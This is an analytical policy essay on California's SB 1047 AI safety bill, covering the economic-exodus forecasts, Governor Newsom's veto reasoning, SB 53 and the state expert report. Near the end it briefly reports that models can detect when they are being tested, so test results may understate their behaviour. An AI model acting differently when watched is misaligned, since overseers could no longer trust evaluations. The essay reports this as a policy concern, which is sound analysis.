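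Small companies had a better argument, that a law could hurt them even if it didn't cover them. According to CalMatters, the founder of the San Diego weather-forecasting company said at the June hearing that stricter rules for powerful models "trickle down", because small companies customise models that large ones build. Few people would start a business that relied on a model that might be shut down because somebody else had misused it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly warned Newsom that the bill would deter small businesses and start-ups from using open-source models to compete with larger rivals. To support its claims about the value of open-source technology, it quoted its own earlier comments to a federal agency. A coalition letter of August 23, posted by the trade association CCIA (2024), said the impact would go "far beyond" the big technology companies and reach independent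 laboratories and academics.

This argument has several steps, and each could fail:

1. The best open models would become large and expensive enough for the bill to cover them.
2. Their developers would stop releasing them, or release weaker versions, because of the bill.
3. Start-ups could not switch to other models at a reasonable cost.
4. California start-ups would suffer more than their competitors elsewhere.

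The first step was plausible. Training Llama 3.1, the largest open model of 2024, had taken over a third of the threshold amount of compute, and training runs were growing fast. The second was also possible, since a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot later repair its safeguards. Nobody offered evidence for the third. The fourth is doubtful because if Meta had stopped publishing its models, a start-up in Texas would have lost them too. The open-source argument therefore supports a forecast of slower progress everywhere better than one of companies leaving California.

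The weather company's founder did not say which model his company built on. A survey could have covered which models California start-ups used, how hard it would be to switch and whether they planned to move. The state has several thousand such companies, and legislators would have learned more from even a few hundred answers than from Encina's tax figures.

### What supporters answered

Wiener replied mainly by pointing to the bill's cost threshold. He told the June hearing that the bill was "not about regulating startups" and that opponents were using "scare tactics". His reply addresses the claim that the bill would directly regulate small companies, but not the weather company's point about indirect harm.

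The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* describes support for the bill from "a host of tech companies", mostly small ones. Ari Kagan, who testified for one of the bill's sponsors, had founded an AI start-up that helped nonprofits build donation software. This support shows that people in the industry disagreed, but not which view was more common. A company that would never train a covered model had little to lose by backing the bill.

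Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), written by committee staff, stated more bluntly than Wiener that the bill's requirements "are not onerous", because they applied only to models costing over $100 million, resembled what developers already claimed to do, and required a shutdown only of models that the developer controlled. It also stated that the bill would not create "exorbitant costs" for start-ups that wanted to train large models.

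Staff were confident but, like Encina, gave no cost figure. A rough estimate was possible, because Chris Painter had told the same hearing that tests would cost at most a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run. If five developers each spent $10 million a year on tests, audits and paperwork, the total of $50 million would be about 0.2 percent of what Bay Area AI start-ups raised in 2023. Costs of this size would not close a substantial portion of the industry. For Encina to be right, most of the damage would have had to come from lawsuits, fear of lawsuits, or developers withholding models.

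Wiener also told OpenAI in August that moving would not help a company escape the bill, because SB 1047 applied to companies that did business in California, wherever they were based. The bill's definition of a developer supports him, since it does not mention location. To avoid the bill, a company would have had to give up its Californian customers as well as its offices. Moving could still have brought some legal advantage, because courts might have limited California's power over a training run in another state. Encina's forecast depended on whether companies could escape the bill by moving, but Encina did not discuss this.

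In the same reply, Wiener said that the technology industry had predicted an exodus before California's 2018 privacy law and that none had occurred. He cited no study, and one example is weak evidence. Encina could have used the approach of a forecast made for that law. In 2019, economists at a Berkeley consulting firm estimated for the state that businesses would spend up to $55 billion on initial compliance. They assumed a cost for each of four company sizes, from $50,000 for the smallest to $2 million for the largest. The total may have been far too high, but anyone who doubted it could see which assumption to dispute.

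### Costs to the state

Administering SB 1047 would also have cost the state money. The June text allowed the proposed Frontier Model Division to charge developers fees to cover its reasonable costs. Wiener removed the division from the bill in August, leaving its work to a board, an existing agency and the Attorney General.

Later estimates for two other California proposals give an idea of what SB 1047 would have cost to run. For SB 53, which created no new regulator, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) puts the Department of Justice's costs at about $2 million a year. In January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California on its finances, assessed a ballot proposal for a commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies. It expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees and penalties would generally cover.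 SB 1047's final version called for more administration than SB 53 but less than a full commission, so its running costs would probably have fallen between the two.

Even tens of millions of dollars would be small beside the tax revenue that Encina said was at risk, so the effect on the state budget depended mainly on whether companies moved. The Legislative Analyst's Office wrote that companies might change their research or investment plans in response to the ballot proposal, and that lower profits or employment would then affect tax revenue. It concluded, "Whether this would occur is uncertain." Encina said that SB 1047 would cause a similar chain of events.

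### Did companies leave after SB 53?

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. That month the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had opposed SB 1047, published Fan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and California's Future*. Fan warned that SB 53 could trigger a "flight" of computing-intensive research to less regulated places. But by his figures, the industry had grown very quickly since the fight over SB 1047. Bay Area companies raised $122 billion for AI in 2025, more than four times Encina's figure for 2023, though the two sources may have counted differently.

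Those figures can't show the effects of SB 53, because the law was not yet in force. At most, they suggest that two years of argument about regulation had not frightened investors away, though the veto may have reassured them.

Fan also reported that California had about 73,500 technology layoffs in 2025, or 43 percent of the national total, while Texas was gaining technology jobs. These layoffs happened after Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. If he had signed it, its opponents could have cited the layoffs as proof that they had been right, which is a good reason not to treat a fall in employment after a new law as evidence that the law caused it.

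Aixploria's *Forbes AI 50 2026* (2026), a short article on the Forbes list of that April, puts 33 of the 50 companies in California, about the same as in 2024. This is weak evidence that the industry stayed, because 20 of the 50 companies were new to the list. If a California company left the state and another took its place on the list, the total would not change. The location of a company's headquarters is also poor evidence of where it does research. xAI, for example, trained Grok-3 in Memphis, Tennessee, while its headquarters were in California.

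Even a complete record of departures under SB 53 would be an imperfect test of the forecasts about SB 1047, because SB 53 requires much less of developers. It doesn't require outside audits, and its main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), developers have to disclose whether they can shut a model down, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability. Penalties under SB 53 are capped at $1 million per violation, while SB 1047's cap for a first violation would have been about $64 million for Grok-3 if training the model cost $644 million.

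If few companies leave California under SB 53, people who thought SB 1047 would have driven them out can reasonably reply that SB 53 was too light to do so. The result would count more heavily against the prediction that any state AI safety law would cause an exodus. A large exodus under SB 53 would be better evidence of SB 1047's likely effects, because the stricter law would presumably have done at least as much damage.

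The forecasts are even harder to test because companies plan offices and data centres years ahead. Companies also have a reason to wait, because President Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order cannot overturn a state law by itself, as Fan points out, but a company that expects Congress or the courts to do so has little reason to leave California.

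Researchers could learn more by comparing developers just above SB 53's revenue threshold with those just below it. If the law drives work away, companies above the threshold should start placing a larger share of their new research jobs outside California, and the smaller companies should not. Few companies are near the threshold, so this comparison would give only a rough estimate, but it would measure an effect of the law, which none of Encina's figures did.

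## What the veto message argued and what it cited

Newsom made little use of the economic forecasts when he vetoed SB 1047. In a message of about 750 words to the state Senate, he wrote that the bill might curtail innovation, but he did not predict that companies would leave California. Most of his argument was about the bill's criteria for which models to regulate.

### The argument in five steps

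Newsom did not number his points, but his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Size and cost are a poor guide to danger, because smaller models may be just as dangerous, and a law limited to large ones could give the public false confidence.
2. A law should consider whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. SB 1047 ignores this.
3. The bill therefore imposes strict standards on large models even when they do basic tasks.
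4. An "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities should inform a law like this, and none informed SB 1047.
5. He should therefore not sign it, although California must act before a catastrophe and may have to act alone.

Newsom presented the first two steps as a choice. The state could regulate by cost and computation, or it could "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". SB 1047 did both, using thresholds to select models and then requiring their developers to assess what harm each model could cause. To evaluate risks regardless of cost and computation, the state would have to make developers test every AI system or find another way to choose which ones to test, and Newsom did not suggest one.

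Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Both criticisms could be right. For example, a city that made every driver over 70 retake the driving test would burden many safe drivers and miss dangerous younger ones. But anyone who makes both objections to that rule should be able to say which drivers the city should test instead.

The third step misdescribes the bill, which placed duties on developers and on operators of large computing clusters, not on businesses that used a finished model. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties under the bill. Newsom was right that the developer would have had to test the model even if it planned to sell the model only for answering emails. However, a general-purpose model trained at that scale can do many other things, and its users decide what to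 use it for.

### Four facts and no test results

Newsom offered four facts in support:

| Fact in the message | Position in September 2024 |
|---|---|
| California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies | The number matches a Forbes list of privately held companies |
| The US AI Safety Institute is developing guidance on national security risks | A voluntary draft had been out since July |
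| State agencies are analysing threats to critical infrastructure | Work on energy was under way; water and communications were to follow |
| He had signed over a dozen AI bills in 30 days | His office listed 18 |

Newsom cited no study, forecast or model evaluation in the message. He wrote that AI capabilities "continue to scale at an impressive pace" but gave no figure. Veto messages are short and rarely cite research, but the omission matters more here because Newsom rejected the bill for lacking evidence. He could have cited OpenAI's "medium" rating for o1-preview's weapons risk, which the company had published seventeen days before the veto.

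The federal guidance does little to support Newsom's argument. The July draft advised developers of general-purpose models to measure the risk of misuse before release, which is close to what SB 1047 required and is unrelated to regulating by use.

The state's own analyses were more relevant but unfinished. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), a press release issued with the veto, says that the state's emergency services office was studying risks to energy infrastructure with the help of frontier AI companies. Newsom told the office to do the same for water in the coming year and for communications shortly after. Neither the veto message nor the press release reports any findings from the energy study.

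The press release counts 17 signed bills but lists 18. Nine of them deal with faked or AI-altered images, voices and video. One defines "artificial intelligence" and another adds AI literacy to the school curriculum, so the phrase "regulating specific, known risks" does not fit every bill. Only one, SB 896, concerns threats that could cause mass casualties, and it orders a risk analysis without restricting anything.

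One of the signed bills, AB 2013, also conflicts with the principle that regulation should depend on use. It requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It has no minimum size and applies to every use except security, aircraft and national defence.

### What "empirical trajectory analysis" could mean

"Trajectory analysis" is not a standard term in AI research. Newsom's press release used a slightly fuller version of the phrase, an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis of frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks". So he wanted an analysis of the largest general-purpose models, the same ones the bill covered, and of what they could do. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the bill focused on models when it should have focused on how they are used.

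The phrase most naturally means a record of how successive models perform on the same tests, extended into the future. Legislators had parts of such a record in Wiener's statement about compute and performance and Andreessen Horowitz's data on the growth of compute. But growth in computing power doesn't show how quickly models are becoming more able to help with a weapon. The University of Illinois hacking study tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which gave two data points for a more useful trend. METR did not publish its measurements of task length until March 2025. On this reading, Newsom was right that the bill lacked such an analysis, but hardly anyone had produced one.

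He could also have meant a count of AI incidents over time. For critical harms, that count would have been zero every year, so any trend would have come from much smaller incidents. SB 1047 would have improved this data by requiring developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General.

A third possibility is a forecast with a probability and a range of dates. Anthropic's warning of serious misuse in "as little as 1-3 years" had a range but no probability. After the veto, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, cited a survey in which 73 percent of AI researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. The release does not name the survey, but the figures match one of 2,778 researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in January 2024. Respondents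 to that survey did give probabilities, and the median answer to one question about human extinction or a similar disaster was 5 percent. But these were opinions about the long run, and a legislator could not learn from them what the next model would be able to do.

The material before the Legislature therefore did not fully meet any of these readings. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence, saying that leading AI minds had crafted it. But Newsom had asked about data, not about who wrote the bill. Wiener's better complaint was that the governor's office had not given him this input while he could still change the text. Newsom's veto message called for an analysis without defining it, and it came after the last vote, when it was too late to supply one.

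In June 2025, Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented the report by Newsom's expert group as the result of this effort.

### Judging a model by its use

Serious research supports Newsom's second step, the deployment objection. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest version in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, some months before the veto. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a harmful website. The email may look like an ordinary deadline reminder, and the model writes it without access to the website. A developer could therefore stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails. They similarly argue that most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about laboratory work.

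In Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024), Timothy Lee drew an analogy to a hypothetical 1984 law requiring chip companies to test every new chip for its potential to help terrorists. He argued that the tests would have achieved little, because the danger depends on the device somebody builds around the chip. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues more generally that evaluations of a model in isolation "cannot adequately surface concrete harms".

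For many harms, such as the bias in the hospital program, this is correct. But SB 1047 was about weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crime, and the chip analogy is weaker for these harms. A chip contains no knowledge of virology, while a model may be able to explain to anyone who asks why their cell culture keeps dying. That ability exists before anyone deploys the model, and developers can test for it.

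A law that regulates uses would also have trouble constraining the most dangerous users. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, imagined al-Qaeda fine-tuning an open model from Meta and asked whether al-Qaeda would comply with California's regulations. Biological attacks are already illegal, so another rule for the attacker would add nothing. The same problem arises if someone steals a model before release, because there is no lawful deployment to regulate. SB 1047 would have required developers to have protections against theft in place before they began training.

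Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences placed at the points attackers target, such as email scanners for phishing, so their approach does not rely on criminals obeying a rule. This works well where a good filter exists, but less well against a new pathogen, because the equivalent defences, vaccines and disease surveillance, take longer to build.

They also support continued testing. They want outsiders to run tests that give early warning of what attackers can do, because developers have an incentive not to look for dangers they can't fix. That would be stricter than SB 1047, which let developers run their own tests and had auditors check compliance. In his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some precautions should apply to the model and others to the system or its setting, which seems sensible.

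Later work mostly agrees that rules about models and rules about their use serve different purposes. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, argues that regulating the most advanced models directly could make up for gaps in rules about use. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) is closer to Newsom's position. It warns that testing before deployment may become "structurally inefficient" as systems gain abilities from sources other than the model.

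Use-based rules might also have been harder on the small companies that opponents wanted to protect, because many thousands of companies use models of SB 1047's scale, while only a handful train them. Dean Ball, who supported the veto, warned in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that such rules lead to paperwork for every new use of AI. He noted that one of Newsom's own orders already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI.

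The objection about deployment is a good reason to pass another law alongside SB 1047, but it doesn't justify dropping tests of whether a model could help someone make or use weapons.

### Demonstrable risks and Newsom's earlier remarks

Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". In the next paragraph he praised federal guidance against "demonstrable risks" and his own bills on "known risks". These statements are consistent only if a risk can be demonstrated before it causes harm, such as by testing. Someone would then have to run the tests, and SB 1047 would have required developers to do so.

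The message could have either meaning, but Newsom's earlier remarks fit the first better. At a Salesforce conference on September 17, he said he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones. TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) suggested that the demonstrable risks might be those covered by five bills he had signed that day, such as election misinformation and AI copies of actors. But on the day of the veto he also signed SB 896, which concerns threats that have not yet materialised.

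Newsom told the same audience that he worried about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He added, "I can't solve for everything. What can we solve for?" Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reports that he described some of the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical". He also suggested that people had overstated how much signing SB 1047 would disrupt the industry overnight, and said he was more concerned about the effect of several wrong bills over several years.

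The bill's effect on open source was probably the strongest argument available to Governor Newsom, because the bill created a problem for developers who publish their models' weights. His veto message does not mention open source. It also does not address the main complaints in the California Chamber of Commerce's veto request, which concerned liability, customer checks and shutdown requirements.

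Newsom also said openly that he found the decision hard. Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that he listened backstage at the conference as two AI leaders argued opposite sides of the bill. He told the newspaper that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was", a remark that also appears in Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He may have been joking, but the remark describes a decision shaped more by persuasion than by a review of evidence.

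In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz used stock prices to check the worry that the bill would harm innovation. On the day of the conference, the chance that SB 1047 would become law fell from 46 to 20 percent on the prediction market Polymarket. If the bill seriously threatened AI, shares in companies such as Nvidia should have risen, but Mowshowitz saw no substantial movement then or on the morning after the veto.

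The test is clever but weak. If the law would have cut Nvidia's value by 5 percent, a 26-point fall in the bill's chances of becoming law should have raised the shares by about 1.3 percent. Nvidia's shares often moved more than that in a day for no obvious reason. The prices are evidence against a disaster for the industry, but not against a moderate cost, and they provide almost no evidence about start-ups.

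### The experts and the first reactions

Newsom named three experts who would help lead the work on new guardrails: Fei-Fei Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. Li said that governing AI well would "depend upon scientific evidence".

Teri Olle, whose organisation had sponsored SB 1047, told Politico it was "ironic" to give this job to outspoken opponents of the bill, and doubted anything meaningful would result. Li answered that if leaders of start-ups and universities had a conflict of interest, so did leaders of big technology companies, who had long had the most influence. Her reply shows that conflicts are common, which is a reason to choose members with different interests. Olle's doubts proved too pessimistic, since Newsom signed SB 53 a year later.

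The companies welcomed the veto. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), OpenAI said it looked forward to working with the state on "deepfakes, child safety, and AI literacy", none of which was the subject of SB 1047. Pelosi thanked Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate". Miles Brundage, whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that her praise fits poorly with the veto message, in which Newsom objected that the bill left out small models.

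Some of the bill's opponents did not accept Newsom's reasoning either. Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse* responded to his claim about smaller models, "I… don't think that was the main problem of the bill, dude." It agreed, however, that rules for a new technology must be adaptable. R Street's *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism* welcomed his focus on how AI is used and wanted a cost-benefit analysis of each use, which neither the bill nor the veto message had provided.

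Nathan Calvin, a supporter of the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble". Jack Clark of Anthropic described the bill as imperfect but promising, and welcomed Newsom's view that AI needs rules.

### Reported political reasons

Many observers thought the message did not give Newsom's real reasons. *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation SB 1047* (Friedland, 2024) separates his stated reasons from the ones observers pointed to, which were lobbying by technology and venture capital firms and opposition from members of Congress.

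*Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, a Politico report by White and Korte (2024), collected several explanations. The investor Kim-Mai Cutler said that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition, especially from an industry whose booms and busts drive the state's income tax revenue. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, said that upsetting technology donors is "a scary thing" for anyone considering a run for president. The report also said that Pelosi's intervention was widely seen as an attempt to weaken Wiener, a likely rival to her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Newsom's spokesman, Bob Salladay, replied that the governor "rejects the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry".

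The Los Angeles Times reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Ron Conway, had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* said that Andreessen Horowitz had hired a Newsom confidant, Jason Kinney, as a lobbyist, and that Conway had reportedly lobbied hard against the bill.

These reports show that Newsom had political reasons to veto SB 1047, but not that those reasons were decisive. He would have had the same donors even if he sincerely thought the bill was a mistake. He had also signed a law that year against "addictive feeds" for children, despite opposition from a trade group whose members include Google, Amazon and Facebook's parent company.

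### Better cases for and against the veto

A stronger defence of the veto than Newsom's would start with the bill's breadth. Ball listed liability rules, audits, customer checks at data centres, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, and argued that only liability had received much public debate. California's governor can strike out individual spending items but must accept or reject a policy bill whole. Newsom could reasonably have approved of the safety protocols and still thought the rules on modified copies would stop companies from publishing large open models.

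Waiting also seemed to carry little risk in September 2024, since no public model had yet passed the compute threshold and the Legislature would return in a few months. Kohler and Klaus (2024) pointed out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that ordinary negligence law already required AI developers to take reasonable care. In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, Bailey (2024) hoped that the delay would allow more research and consensus.

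The case against the veto starts from Newsom's own concessions that "safety protocols must be adopted", that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and that it might have to act without Congress. SB 1047's core requirement was that developers write a safety protocol and follow it. Newsom had no alternative ready, and much of what he cited as a substitute was voluntary or unfinished. If he wanted to know how the capabilities of frontier models were changing, mandatory tests were one of the best ways to find out. The delay also did harm, because SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026. By then xAI had released Grok-3, which was well above the threshold, with no state safety law to follow.

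SB 53 also gives some indication of which of Newsom's reasons mattered. It covers models based on their training compute, as SB 1047 did, and its main duties do not depend on where anyone deploys them. Either Newsom had changed his mind about the first two steps of his argument, or they had never been enough to make him reject a bill. The clearest differences were that SB 53 required less of developers and that he now had the support of an expert report. In the signing announcement from the Office of the Governor of California (2025), the three experts praised SB 53 for moving towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report. Kohler and Klaus had used the same phrase to describe SB 1047 a year earlier.

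## How much evidence should come before regulation

At the June 2024 hearing on SB 1047, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin told Wiener that many opponents thought the bill premature because nobody yet knew the risks. She asked him, "What do you think the harm is in waiting?" According to CalMatters, Wiener cited data privacy and social media. He said industry had urged lawmakers to hold off on both until they could see the harm, and lawmakers ended up reacting too late.

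Wiener's examples show that delaying regulation can be harmful, but they do not show that lawmakers lacked evidence. California had required companies to report data breaches since 2003, yet it passed no broad privacy law until 2018, and Congress still has not passed one. The harms in his examples also built up over years. An engineered pandemic could do much of its damage before a legislature had time to meet, so waiting might be more dangerous in that case.

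Joe Patterson, the committee's vice chair, drew the opposite lesson from the internet. He wondered whether it would have advanced as far under the kind of regulation California now applies to technology. Irwin also asked the opponents what would happen if the bill slowed AI down. The founder of the weather-forecasting company replied that his forecasts helped farmers save water and landowners prevent catastrophic fires. Delaying a useful technology does harm too, but nobody at the hearing tried to compare that harm with the harm the bill was meant to prevent.

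Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee had already sided with early regulation in the spring, when they quoted a March 2024 report by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre wrote that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late" because AI develops faster than governments make policy, nobody can reliably predict what a new system will be able to do, and models spread quickly after release.

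Later events support the first reason. SB 53 took effect almost two years after Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In roughly that time, the software tasks that METR found leading models could handle grew from minutes to hours long. But Scharre's second reason also counts against early rules, because lawmakers who cannot predict what a system will do may regulate the wrong thing. The British philosopher David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. He argued that people can easily change a technology's course when it is young, but by the time they know what harm it will do, changing it is hard.

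### What waiting costs and what it can teach

A legislature choosing between acting and waiting needs to know the yearly cost of the rule (*C*), the yearly chance of the harm without it (*p*), the size of the loss (*L*), and the share of the danger the rule would remove (*r*). Leaving aside what it might learn by waiting, the rule is worth having if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a rule costs $10 million a year and guards against a loss of $500 million, the dollar threshold in SB 1047's definition of critical harm. The rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of that loss by two percentage points, because 2 percent of $500 million is $10 million. If the chance is 10 percent a year without the rule, the rule has to cut it by a fifth to break even. If the chance is 1 percent, even a rule that eliminated the risk would cost more than it saved.

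The value of waiting depends on where new evidence comes from and how easily the state can undo a law. Suppose legislators think the yearly chance of the $500 million loss is equally likely to be 8 percent or zero, and that the rule would halve it. If the chance is 8 percent, the rule saves an average of $20 million a year and costs $10 million a year. If it is zero, the state wastes $10 million a year. On average the rule breaks even, but after a year of evidence legislators would know which case was true. The table gives the average net benefit over five years.

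| Situation | Act now | Wait for the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence arrives anyway, and the state can repeal the law after a year | $20 million | $20 million |
| Evidence arrives anyway, but the law lasts five years | $0 | $20 million |
| Evidence arrives only if the law requires it, and the state can repeal the law after a year | $20 million | $0 |

In this example, uncertainty alone is not a reason to wait to regulate. Waiting helps when a mistaken law would be hard to reverse, but it is the wrong choice when the law itself would produce the evidence.

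The Legislature could have repealed SB 1047 in any later session, but new boards and audit requirements tend to last, and a developer that had stopped publishing its models might not have started again. Much of the evidence on what models can do arrived without the law, because companies voluntarily published test results and outside researchers ran their own tests. Evidence from inside the companies, such as safety incidents and security failures, was less likely to come out unless a law required it.

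Irreversible harm usually strengthens the case for acting early. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a choice is permanent and more information is on the way, it makes sense to give up some benefit now to keep other options open. A company can rebuild a damaged computer network, but nobody can bring back the victims of a pandemic or recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded. The same reasoning applies to anything valuable that a bad law would permanently destroy. Opponents could have used it to defend open-source AI, where a developer's decision not to publish might shut out a whole line of research.

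The size of the loss also matters, because $500 million was only the minimum. If one critical harm in a hundred caused $1 trillion in damage, the average loss would be more than $10 billion, and the $10 million rule would break even by cutting the yearly chance of a critical harm by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This kind of argument can justify nearly any rule if someone imagines a large enough disaster, so it needs an independent reason to think the disaster is possible.

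A rule's expected benefit is hard to estimate when the risk is poorly known. If a rule would remove a fifth of the danger, and the yearly chance of a $500 million loss is somewhere between 0.01 and 10 percent, the rule is worth between $10,000 and $10 million a year. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in July 2024 that probability estimates for AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, since there is no record of similar events and no accepted theory to calculate from. Estimates for smaller catastrophes share some of this weakness. The uncertainty counts against confident claims by either side and favours rules that are cheap, easy to change and likely to narrow the range of estimates, such as a duty to test models and report the results.

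### The expert group Newsom convened

The group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes published a draft report on March 18, 2025 and the final version on June 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 contributors, all from Stanford, Berkeley or the Carnegie Endowment. It identifies Li as a Stanford academic and does not mention her start-up.

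Supporters of SB 1047 had feared that opponents would dominate the group. Two professors had headed the academics' letter asking for a veto. One of them, Joseph Gonzalez, was a senior adviser, and the other, Ion Stoica, reviewed the draft. But the two dozen reviewers also included Yoshua Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both backed the bill. Narayanan, who wants most defences placed outside the model, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, were reviewers too. The reviewers did not necessarily agree with the final text.

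The group reviewed published research and compared AI with earlier technologies, but did not test any models. It relied heavily on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio had led with 96 experts. It also defined evidence more broadly than Newsom's veto message seemed to, including simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as harms that have already happened. It pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do great damage.

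That example is correct, but physicists had a well-tested theory of how a bomb would work. No comparable theory links the size of an AI model to its usefulness for making a weapon. Predictions about AI can still count as evidence, though they deserve less confidence than predictions in physics.

Three historical cases take up much of the report:

- **The internet.** In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Researchers had warned about weak security since the 1970s, but by the time the internet became a commercial network its early design was hard to change.
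- **Tobacco.** Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and the companies' own research confirmed it while they publicly stressed uncertainty. The first compulsory warning, in 1966, was a single line on the packet.
- **Energy.** ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, but the company told the public that such projections were speculative.

The internet case is the closest to Irwin's question, because people knew about a weakness before it caused a disaster. It is less helpful on what to do, since the group names no law that legislators in the 1970s could have passed to fix the problem. The group's cost figures are also inconsistent. It says the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", but then puts consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

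In the tobacco and energy cases, companies hid evidence, which is a different problem from a lack of evidence. These cases support disclosure rules more than limits on what a company may build. The group wrote that it did not mean to suggest AI companies had the same motives, and several of those companies had published worrying results about their own models.

In all three cases, somebody acted too late. The group added shorter examples of rules that worked, including seat belts and building codes, but no full case in which early regulation held back something useful. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 could have been one. It limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag, and Parliament kept much of it in force for three decades. A fair answer to Irwin would need both kinds of case and some estimate of how common each is.

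### What the group recommended

Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill. They called thresholds such as training compute "often imperfect but necessary tools" and told policymakers to make sure they could change both the measure and the number. In a passage that Assembly staff later quoted, they wrote that training compute, if a law uses it at all, may work best as an initial filter for deciding which developers deserve a closer look. SB 1047's supporters had defended its compute threshold in similar terms, but the bill's fixed cost minimum would not have been as flexible as the group recommended.

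The group summarised its approach as "trust but verify". It wanted companies to publish more about their safety practices and tests, and outsiders to check what they published. It recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and for independent researchers who test models. It also proposed a system for reporting harmful incidents, with compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Most of these measures would produce evidence as well as improve safety, so they fit the third row of the table above.

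The final report also described new evidence of risk, some of it from the three months since the draft. Google had said that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early warning level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The report added that models can often detect when they are being tested, so test results might understate what the models would do in ordinary use.

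### Was this the missing trajectory analysis?

Newsom had asked the group for the trajectory analysis he found missing from SB 1047, and its report only partly met that request. Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted the request when Wiener based a bill on the report.

It did report that training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and training data about 2.5-fold. It also explained how developers had begun to improve models by using more computation when running them, and it listed recent warnings from three companies. But it did not compare how successive models performed on the same dangerous task or project the results forward. The group repeated the international report's finding that experts disagreed on whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, with some evidence for each view.

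After nine months, the state's chosen experts had produced a good summary of the evidence and a set of principles, but no forecast. That should have disappointed anyone who took the veto message literally. Probably nobody could have produced a reliable forecast. If so, Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for lacking a forecast that nobody could provide, and he later signed SB 53 without one.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

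In a similar debate outside California, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, criticised calls to hold AI regulation to a high standard of proof. The paper accepted that evidence is indispensable, but argued that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because new or hard-to-measure harms leave less evidence than familiar ones and AI companies control much of the information that would reveal them. It noted that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

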